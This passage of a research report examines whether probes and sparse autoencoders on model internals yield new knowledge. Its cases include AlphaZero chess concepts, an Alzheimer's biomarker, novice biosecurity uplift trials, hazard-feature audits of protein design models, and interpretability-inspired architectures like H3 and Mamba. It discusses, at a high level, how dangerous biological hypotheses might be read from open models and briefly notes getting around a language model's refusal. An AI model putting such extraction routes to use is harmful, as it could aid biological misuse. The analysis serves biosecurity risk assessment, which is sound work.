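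Somebody still has to list the steps and the options. A language model could suggest them, but this works badly for knowledge that never appears in a model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues could test for such knowledge only because they already knew the answers. If the list lacks the right option, the probe will still rank a wrong one first.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In chess, where mistakes are harmless and a strong program can check the moves, researchers have gone beyond recognizing concepts that people already know. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could decode many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts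 that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along that line of play with those along worse lines. For each candidate concept, they looked for a direction v, other than all zeros, such that:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activation at a given step of the chosen line, and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse line. Suppose the chosen line gives the activations (2, 1) and then (3, 0), while the worse line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) passes because it scores at least as high on the chosen line at both steps, with 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where it scores 0 on the chosen line and 2 on the worse one. Among the directions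 that passed, the method favoured those with few non-zero entries and small values. It also reversed the inequality to look for concepts that AlphaZero's chosen lines avoided.

To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers where AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of activations than human games did. In one of these layers, activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, which suggested that the layer might encode something absent from human play.

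This produced too many candidate concepts, and many were familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

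The next filter tested whether each concept was new. The researchers tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave a closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They attempted four puzzles per concept unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then attempted four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

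| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined performance rose from 25% to 47%. It improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a long-term advantage, against the usual principle of not trading a valuable piece for less valuable ones.

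Schut and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept. They note that the sample was small, that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the training may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A second group who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers ran that comparison with the program they used as a student, but not with people.

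The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's ordinary output, its moves. They never saw an activation or a description of a concept, and the extraction method does not produce written descriptions. The researchers used the internals to choose which positions to show them. This selection was useful because AlphaZero can produce endless moves, but it provides much less than a written explanation of a new strategy would. The researchers chose world champions because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could absorb the concepts. If a dangerous concept took the same form, most people could not use it.

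A model's most useful knowledge may also be the hardest to describe in human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

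### A possible signal of Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire studied a medical model and arrived at a hypothesis that people could put into words. The model, Pleiades, is a biological foundation model with 7 billion parameters, built by Prima Mente and trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control how genes behave. With a further classifier on top, it can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in a blood sample. Goodfire wanted to know how it does this.

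Goodfire first trained probes on the model's last layer. The probes could accurately read a DNA fragment's methylation and length, but could less accurately read where in the genome it came from. The researchers then trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

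To test the idea, they built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. They took seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the training data, which came from 81 people, and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90% of the resamples. They then tested the classifier on an independent group of 25 people.

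| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than chance to nearly perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. A test on 25 people cannot show which signal is better. The final classifier, which used all three kinds of measurement, scored 0.51 on a separate set of Parkinson's data, so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's.

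Researchers were already using the lengths of DNA fragments to look for cancer, so someone could have tried the same for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", or choosing which of many possible signals to test first. Reading a model for this purpose can save scientists a great deal of work, but it is a smaller step than discovering a kind of signal nobody had considered.

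Once Goodfire had the hypothesis, it no longer needed the model. Anyone with suitable blood samples can measure fragment lengths and run a simple classifier. If researchers read a dangerous hypothesis from a model, and the hypothesis was equally simple and leaked, restricting access to the model afterwards would not stop it from spreading.

### Looking for unknown concepts

The case for using internals in science rests on this ability to suggest hypotheses. *Position*, which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, contrasts this use with tasks where the researcher already has a concept in mind. SAEs have often disappointed on those tasks. In one set of 113 classification problems, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations. This makes sense, since an SAE's reconstruction loses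 some of the activation's information.

An SAE is more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. To learn why some headlines attract more readers, for example, researchers can train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, pick out the features that best predict readership, and have a language model describe each in words. This produces hypotheses, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. *Position* cites a study in which this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

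An "unknown" concept in this argument can be a familiar one, such as surprise, where the discovery is that it predicts clicks. Similarly, the new part of the Pleiades result was the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's. A new connection between familiar facts could still matter for dangerous knowledge, but a feature that nobody had searched for is not necessarily new science.

*Position* also points out that an unreliable feature does little harm here, because researchers can check the hypothesis without it by labeling headlines as surprising or not and counting the clicks. This argument is strong when a hypothesis is easy and safe to test. But if the hypothesis is a dangerous one about a pathogen, both an attacker and a cautious safety team could be left not knowing whether it is true.

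### Signals that a model does not use

As Sharkey and colleagues warned, a probe can read information the model never uses. Such information can remain in an activation because training didn't force the network to discard it.

Some of that information comes straight from the input. A probe that reads a DNA fragment's length from Pleiades recovers something anyone could find by counting. Biologists would have learned nothing about Alzheimer's from the probe's success alone. To find out what the classifier relied on for its diagnosis, Goodfire turned from probes to tracing the effect of each feature. The useful discovery was that it relied on fragment length.

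A more direct test is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, warned that a model might represent a concept without using it, and tested for this by amplifying the concept. If amplifying a concept makes the program play better in positions where the concept applies, the program can probably use it.

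For someone looking for dangerous knowledge, a fact that the model does not use may be just as valuable as one it does, provided a decoder can read it. But a model's use of a fact is some evidence of the fact's quality, because training rewards a network for relying on information that improves its predictions. Unused information has not been selected in this way.

Even a signal that a model relies on may not be a cause of what it predicts. Goodfire accepts that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or might only be correlated with something else, such as how the samples were collected. If a clinic had stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage broke up the DNA, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without revealing anything about the disease. Testing on people from an independent group makes this kind of error less likely but does not rule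 it out.

A purely predictive finding from a biological model may be more useful for diagnosis than for making a weapon. A doctor can diagnose a disease from a reliable signal that does not cause it, but someone who wants to change how an organism behaves needs to know what causes the behaviour, and a correlation may mislead them.

### How much written answers help in the laboratory

Language models can already write working procedures, which are the most usable kind of knowledge, so trials that give people access to these models show how much even that kind of knowledge helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).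 They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was available. The language models often did better on their own than the novices did with them.

Results in a physical laboratory were much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The models ran without safety classifiers.

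Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Among those with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. People with language models also tended to get further through each task. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

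Language models may still have helped participants in the laboratory trial. So few people finished the core tasks that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected far more people to finish (27% with language models and 12% without). Even so, the effect was probably much smaller than in the computer-based trial. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

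One common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A written procedure may include a step to check that the cells are healthy, but recognising a healthy cell takes experience. Hong and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. But more than half of the participants with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

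In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that frequent incorrect advice from the models was another obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kinds of questions, so better answers could narrow the gap between laboratory and computer results, even if they never replace hands-on practice.

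There is little other laboratory evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. Neither established a benefit. Reflection acknowledges that its own trial's result was not statistically significant, and that the trial tested only written plans, so it could not show whether the plans would work or whether the participants had the skill to carry them out. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

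Machines and training may also lower the barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. In another project, AI agents directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. A robot that can carry out a written procedure reduces the need for a person with hands-on lab skills.

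If complete written advice helped novices only modestly in 2025, a topic label or a recognised answer would probably have helped them even less. But the people most likely to read a biological model's internals are not novices. They may have years of laboratory experience, or work with people who do, and they can spot a bad suggestion and fill in missing steps. A one-sentence hypothesis could help them more than a full procedure helps a beginner. The novice trials provide almost no evidence about this group.

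They also provide little evidence about capability insights, because someone can write a new training method as code and try it on a small network first. If it works there, others can copy the procedure exactly, which is rarely possible for an experiment with living cells.

In biology, someone might use the activations of a protein or DNA model to find a hypothesis that is missing from the literature, then use a language model to help turn it into a procedure. If the language model refused, they would have to get around the refusal or work out the procedure alone. Safeguards on answers can therefore still slow down someone whose idea came from a different model's activations.

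## What has been found inside protein and genome models

Protein and genome models cannot produce explanations in words, so reading their internals is a main way to turn what they have learned into something people can understand. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, by Adams, Bai and colleagues, calls this "studying the model to study the biology". Biologists can also learn from the outputs alone, by altering the input many times and watching the predictions change, but they have to infer the general rule themselves.

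Anyone with the skill can try to extract knowledge from these models, since the models cannot refuse and developers usually release the weights. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues introduced Evo 2 in the preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* and released its parameters, code and training data. In 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a protein model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, along with SAEs for it. The SAE readings for 6.8 billion proteins are also free to download, as Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, so someone with a laptop can study the features without running the model.

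Some chatbots can also predict protein sequences. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model in the comparison. The latest Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public after their training ended, so they had not memorised the answers. Anthropic keeps the weights of these models private, so outsiders cannot inspect the activations behind the predictions. Tu measured only prediction, and a model that predicts proteins well may still be unable to explain how.

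### Matching features to known biology

Researchers usually interpret a biological model's features by comparing them with existing biological labels. In *InterPLM* (2024; published in *Nature Methods* in 2025), Simon and Zou did this for a small version of the protein model ESM-2, with 8 million parameters and six layers. They trained an SAE on each layer to represent its 320-dimensional activations using a dictionary of 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of proteins, such as binding sites and structural motifs.

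They had to adjust the scoring, because a database label may cover hundreds of amino acids while a feature responds to only a few of them. One feature responded to two positions in every region of a certain type and nowhere else. Its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so its ordinary F1 score would be:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it. That raises recall to 1, which also raises the F1 score.

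By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's units. The features covered 143 different concepts, while the units covered only 15. Simon and Zou also shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept, although hundreds responded to a particular type of amino acid. The more complex concepts must therefore have come from what ESM-2 had learned, not from the protein sequences alone.

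Brixi and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer of Evo 2, using a billion letters of DNA, and looked for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with a known label than elsewhere. They found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where gene-activating proteins attach, and for structural elements of the encoded proteins. The gene-structure features also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because mammals share much of their gene structure.

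Another Evo 2 feature responded to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It also responded to some regions that contained genes typical of prophages but that a standard tool had not marked. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on a wider set of genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others, so a label that fits a feature well in one organism may fit badly in another. As a detector, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

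Goodfire, which worked on the Evo 2 features, reported in *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* that the model represents the tree of life as a manifold, roughly a curved surface in activation space. It said that the more closely related two species are, the closer together they lie on this surface. Evo 2 had learned only to predict the next letter of DNA and had never been given an evolutionary tree.

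It is less clear how much the model has learned about evolution. Related species also tend to have similar proportions of each DNA letter and similar common fragments, so a model that tracked only these features would place relatives close together too. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* found that existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, despite doing well on standard tasks. Those were protein models, so the finding does not directly contradict Goodfire's. Goodfire also needed the evolutionary tree biologists already had to recognise the structure it found in the model.

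### Features that match no label

Most features don't match any known label. In ESM-2, fewer than 20% of features across the layers did. The rest could be undiscovered biology, finer versions of familiar concepts, or accidents of how the SAE divided the activations.

Sometimes the error is in the database. Simon and Zou found a feature for which all but one of the strongly activating proteins had a certain label. A second database confirmed that the exception should have had it too. Another feature pointed to possible binding sites in some enzymes for which Swiss-Prot recorded none, but nobody had yet checked them.

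Researchers increasingly ask a language model to describe features that have no label. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe what they had in common. They then had Claude use the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72. Claude could also see the database entry for each protein, which probably helped most with features related to things biologists already record.

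ESMC has a much larger catalogue. GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of its SAE. The largest groups are structural motifs (3,096 features), sites that bind other molecules (2,984) and domains, the semi-independent units of a protein (2,254). Hu and colleagues list 11 categories that together cover 16,113 features, or 98% of the catalogue.

That doesn't mean biologists understand 98% of what ESMC has learned. ESMC is hundreds of times larger than the model Simon and Zou studied, so its features may be clearer, but the standard for labeling them is also looser. A feature can fail to match an expert's label, but a language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description, drawing on the biology it has read about. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that such descriptions can sound coherent but be verifiably false.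 For example, a description might tie a feature to a pattern at one end of a protein when the feature also responds at the other end. The researchers therefore turn each label into a prediction that could prove wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested whether ESMC's features could help classify unfamiliar enzymes. Biochemists sort enzymes into seven broad classes by the kind of reaction they catalyze, and divide these into subclasses. The researchers left out one subclass at a time, trained a simple classifier on the rest using ESMC's features, and tested whether it could identify the broad class of the omitted enzymes. Across 60 subclasses, it was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short fragments of sequence and 14.3% for guessing.

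The features evidently contain some general information about chemistry. But biologists had already classified all of these enzymes, and the classifier could only assign them to the seven existing classes. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that look like enzymes. They found these by searching existing database labels for keywords, so the list did not come from the model's internals.

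Researchers may be unable to interpret even a model's most influential features when few labels are available. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together and how tightly they bind. Using 291 of 16,384 features, they accounted for about half of the variation in the model's predictions of binding strength. Most of the ten most influential features responded to the small molecules, for which databases have few labels, and the researchers could not say what those features represented.

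Researchers have gone a little beyond known labels in harmless cases. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for what makes nanobodies, small antibody fragments, resistant to heat. The features linked to heat resistance corresponded to some known stabilising elements and some candidates that nobody had characterised. Experts had to interpret the features largely by hand. Like the link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire found in Pleiades, the new candidates were hypotheses to test.

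### Explaining genetic variants

The largest practical use of Evo 2's internals so far is in medical genetics. When doctors sequence the genome of a child with a rare illness, they often find a change in the DNA, called a variant, whose effect nobody knows. About 2 million of the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database, have this uncertain status. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes an attempt to predict and explain the effects of variants. Goodfire worked with the Mayo Clinic, a US medical centre that has a financial interest in the technology.

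The researchers first trained a probe to tell harmful variants from harmless ones by comparing Evo 2's activations for the DNA with and without the variant. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it was not trained on.

A doctor can't learn from that score what a variant does, so the team trained many more probes, each for one known biological annotation, and measured how far each variant shifted their readings. If a probe for splice sites, where a cell cuts and joins a gene's message, gives 0.95 for the normal DNA and 0.15 for the changed DNA, the variant has probably destroyed a splice site. *EVEE* (2026), the public dataset behind the project, holds roughly 4,900 such readings for each variant. A language model then combines them with background information about the gene and writes an explanation.

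Another language model rated the explanations for 154 well-understood variants 3.8 out of 5 on average. Explanations written without Evo 2's readings scored 2.8, so much of the quality came from what the writing model could infer from basic facts about the variant. Goodfire describes all the explanations as hypotheses that need experiments and expert review.

Goodfire also acknowledges that these probes can reveal only mechanisms biologists already know. If a variant causes disease in a way nobody has described, the first probe might correctly classify it as harmful, but the others could not identify the mechanism. Applying known concepts to millions of unexplained cases could still be very valuable to patients.

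### An audit for hazard-related features

Yu and Olson (2026) used the same methods to look for features related to hazards in two popular open-weight models: RFdiffusion3, which designs new proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how proteins fold. Their paper, *VFUSE*, describes what is, to their knowledge, the first such audit of a protein design model. They wanted a way to monitor these models that would also show which parts of a protein caused it to be flagged, which existing screening tools do not do.

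Researchers collected 275 pairs of proteins, each with one protein from an existing list of hazards and a harmless one of similar length. They recorded the models' activations for every protein at several layers and trained SAEs. They also fitted simple probes to separate the hazardous proteins from the harmless ones, using the original activations for one set of probes and the SAE features for another.

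Proteins come in families with shared ancestry, and a probe that has seen one member of a hazardous family can recognise its relatives without learning anything general about harm. Yu and Olson therefore ran a stricter test, in which all the proteins of a related group went either into the training data or into the test data. These were the AUROC scores:

| Model and layer | Original activations | SAE features |
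|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| RFdiffusion3, layer 8 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| RFdiffusion3, layer 12 | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| RoseTTAFold3, layer 12 | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| RoseTTAFold3, layer 16 | 0.776 | 0.758 |

The best result, 0.817, means the probe would rank a randomly chosen hazardous protein above a randomly chosen harmless one about 82% of the time. The same probe scored 0.877 when related proteins could appear in both the training and test sets, so some of that higher score came from recognising protein families.

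The improvement from 0.763 to 0.817 that Yu and Olson emphasise is uncertain. They repeated each test on five portions of the data, and the standard deviation between portions was 0.102 for the SAE features and 0.136 for the original activations, both larger than the improvement. The SAE also helped noticeably at only one of the five layers, and the biggest of five differences will often look impressive by chance. On a second, larger dataset, which they used only with RoseTTAFold3, SAE features did better at both layers (0.848 against 0.807, and 0.820 against 0.803). An advantage is plausible, but 275 pairs are too few to establish it.

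It is also unclear what the probe detects. Yu and Olson excluded anything tagged as toxic, virulent or viral from the harmless group. This was a sensible precaution, but the hazardous group includes viral proteins, so a feature that responds to viral proteins in general, dangerous or not, would help separate the groups.

Some single features did nearly as well as the whole probe. At layer 12 of RFdiffusion3, about 340 features differed significantly between the two groups, and the best had an AUROC of 0.819 by itself. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Yu and Olson picked the feature out of 12,288 using the same proteins they scored it on. The top four features each responded most strongly to proteins from a different class of hazard.

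To test whether such features influence what the model designs, they tried steering, which means changing a feature's value while the model runs. In preliminary experiments, steering had no effect on how hazardous a separate classifier rated the proteins. Steering has worked in ESM-2, a different kind of protein model, though only a simple pattern was involved. Simon and Zou raised the value of features for a repeating pattern, and this changed the model's predictions several positions away. The failure in RFdiffusion3 leaves it unclear whether the model uses the hazard-related features at all, and there is no evidence that raising their values would produce more dangerous designs.

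Ordinary screening tools, which use only a protein's sequence, may already do better than the audit. The best of those that Yu and Olson cite had an AUROC of 0.92, though they say the comparison is unfair because that score comes from a different dataset and a tool built only for that task. The audit's main advantage is that it can identify which parts of a protein triggered it.

Neither kind of tool could screen designs on its own if hazardous ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 designs are hazardous, and a probe catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 30% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.82 allows. It would flag 80 hazardous designs and 29,970 harmless ones, so about one in 376 flagged designs would be hazardous.

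### Known hazards and unknown ones

Yu and Olson started from a list of proteins that biologists already considered dangerous, and found features that partly reproduce it. Such features can help screeners recognise a listed hazard in a design that looks unfamiliar. They might also point to a dangerous protein missing from the list, as one of Simon and Zou's features pointed to a missing database label. In both cases the kind of harm is already known, and biologists learn little from the features about what makes a protein dangerous.

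Some methods are designed to find known concepts. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) assigns part of the SAE's dictionary to predefined biological concepts before training. The resulting features match those concepts more closely than ordinary SAE features do, which would suit a screening tool. Any unexpected concepts would have to come from the unassigned part of the dictionary.

Much in ordinary biology may still be undiscovered. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 a leading database held only about 350 expert-catalogued motifs, which are short functional patterns. Tools trained on that catalogue favour the patterns already in it, so the researchers used an SAE that learns without labels.

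The worrying case would be a feature that captures a property, unknown to biologists, that makes a protein or organism dangerous. No researchers are publicly known to have found one inside a biological model. This is less reassuring than it would be in most fields, because a team that found one would have good reason not to announce it.

Hazardous knowledge would probably be hard to find in current models, partly because they seem better at learning which things occur together than at learning what causes what. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) catalogued more than 107,000 features in Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Many corresponded to known pathways and groups of interacting proteins. Kendiukhov then tested the features against experiments in which scientists had turned down individual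 genes, including 48 that control other genes. Only three of the 48 produced a feature response specific to the genes they control, and adding data from more tissues raised this to five. Kendiukhov concluded that the limit was what the models had learned, which a better sparse autoencoder would not fix.

Protein and DNA models learn from different data, so they may contain more about causes. But developers have left some of the most relevant material out of training. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants.

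These obstacles may shrink as models grow. Simon and Zou's SAEs came from a model with 8 million parameters, while ESMC has 6 billion. Feature descriptions are improving too, but people are releasing features much faster than anyone can check them. Yu and Olson published their SAEs with a catalogue of hazard-related features, and Biohub's 16,384 features are public with descriptions by GPT-5. If one of those descriptions is wrong and the feature captures something dangerous, anyone can already download that feature.

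## Whether findings about model internals have sped up AI development

There is more public evidence about capability insights than about dangerous biology, because developers often publish their designs and explain where the ideas came from. Findings about model internals have influenced several leading open-weight language models, mostly by helping make them cheaper to run or easier to train. Nobody has shown that a major advance depended on such a finding.

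### Induction heads and H3

The most cited case is H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a 2022 language model design. Its designers took their test tasks from research on how existing models continue a pattern.

Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. At each token, units called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens and copy information from those with high weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete patterns of the form A B ... A with another B. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The model can predict "sat" in three steps:

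1. At the first "sat", a head in an early layer records that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer gives a high weight to the token that came after "cat" before, which is "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" and raises its probability as the next token.

This also works on random tokens, so the heads carry out a general procedure rather than reproducing memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its input. Their evidence was strong for small models but only correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provided more direct evidence. Switching off the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance, while switching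 off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to improve state space models, an alternative to attention that needs less computation. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, but such models were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers gave small models two tasks. One was to recall which token had followed a special marker. The other, associative recall, was to find the value paired with a given key, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the model should answer 2.

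| Two-layer model | Marker task (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not reliably recall what followed a particular token or compare tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both. One part stores recent tokens, and another can hold a token for the rest of the text. H3 compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these parts by other signals from the input. For example, it can store a 2 because an "a" came before it, then output the 2 when "a" appears again.

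The improvement carried over to ordinary web text. On perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, H3 scored 21.0, close to a transformer's 20.6 and well ahead of the older models' 24.9 and 24.0. A hybrid with two attention layers among its 12 scored 19.6, beating the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the marker task without attention layers, scored 19.8 with two of them, so most of the hybrid's success didn't require the new layer.

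H3's design also drew on work outside interpretability. Associative recall came from earlier research, and the architecture's structure drew on linear attention, an existing way to reduce the computation attention requires. Hyena, a later architecture based on H3, drew more explicitly on interpretability. Its designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" inspiring research that included the papers on induction heads and on Neel Nanda's modular-addition network.

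### From H3 to current models

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. H3 did not become the state of the art, but its descendants have done better than the post predicted.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. They made the layer's settings depend on the current token, so that the layer could keep relevant information and discard the rest. Their "intuition" for this mechanism came from two test tasks, including the induction-head task. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

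Mamba layers now appear in some of the largest open-weight models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of hybrid models made mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers. Mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their weights for each token. The largest model has 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that this model produces text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other leading open models, with similar accuracy. The architecture explains only part of this difference, since the models also differ in size and NVIDIA ran its own on different software. The smallest advantage was over Qwen 3.5, which is also a hybrid.

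According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer. Gated DeltaNet builds on Mamba-2, but also on research into linear attention that began before H3. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01 and Kimi Linear among the other recent models that use similar layers.

All these hybrids keep some full attention, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests why. In the hybrids it examined, attention still retrieves information from earlier in the text, while the layers that use less compute help determine what to retrieve. The ability that H3's designers tried to reproduce therefore still comes largely from attention.

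Interpretability helped designers see what was missing from layers that need less compute, which probably saved them some time. They might have solved the problem without it, since recurrent networks had long used gates to control what they store, and Gu and Dao relate Mamba's mechanism to those gates. Nobody knows how much later Mamba would have appeared without the work on induction heads.

### Attention sinks

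Another finding about internals has influenced current models more directly. Attention heads in many transformers give a large share of their weight to the first token, even when it is irrelevant, which researchers call an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Each head gives token i a score, s_i, and converts the scores into weights:

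weight of token i = e^(s_i) / [e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_n)]

If a text has two irrelevant tokens that both score 0, each gets a weight of 50%. One solution is to add a learned term, e^b, to the bottom of the fraction. With b = 3, each token's weight falls to 1 / (20.1 + 2), or about 4.5%, and the other 91% goes to no token.

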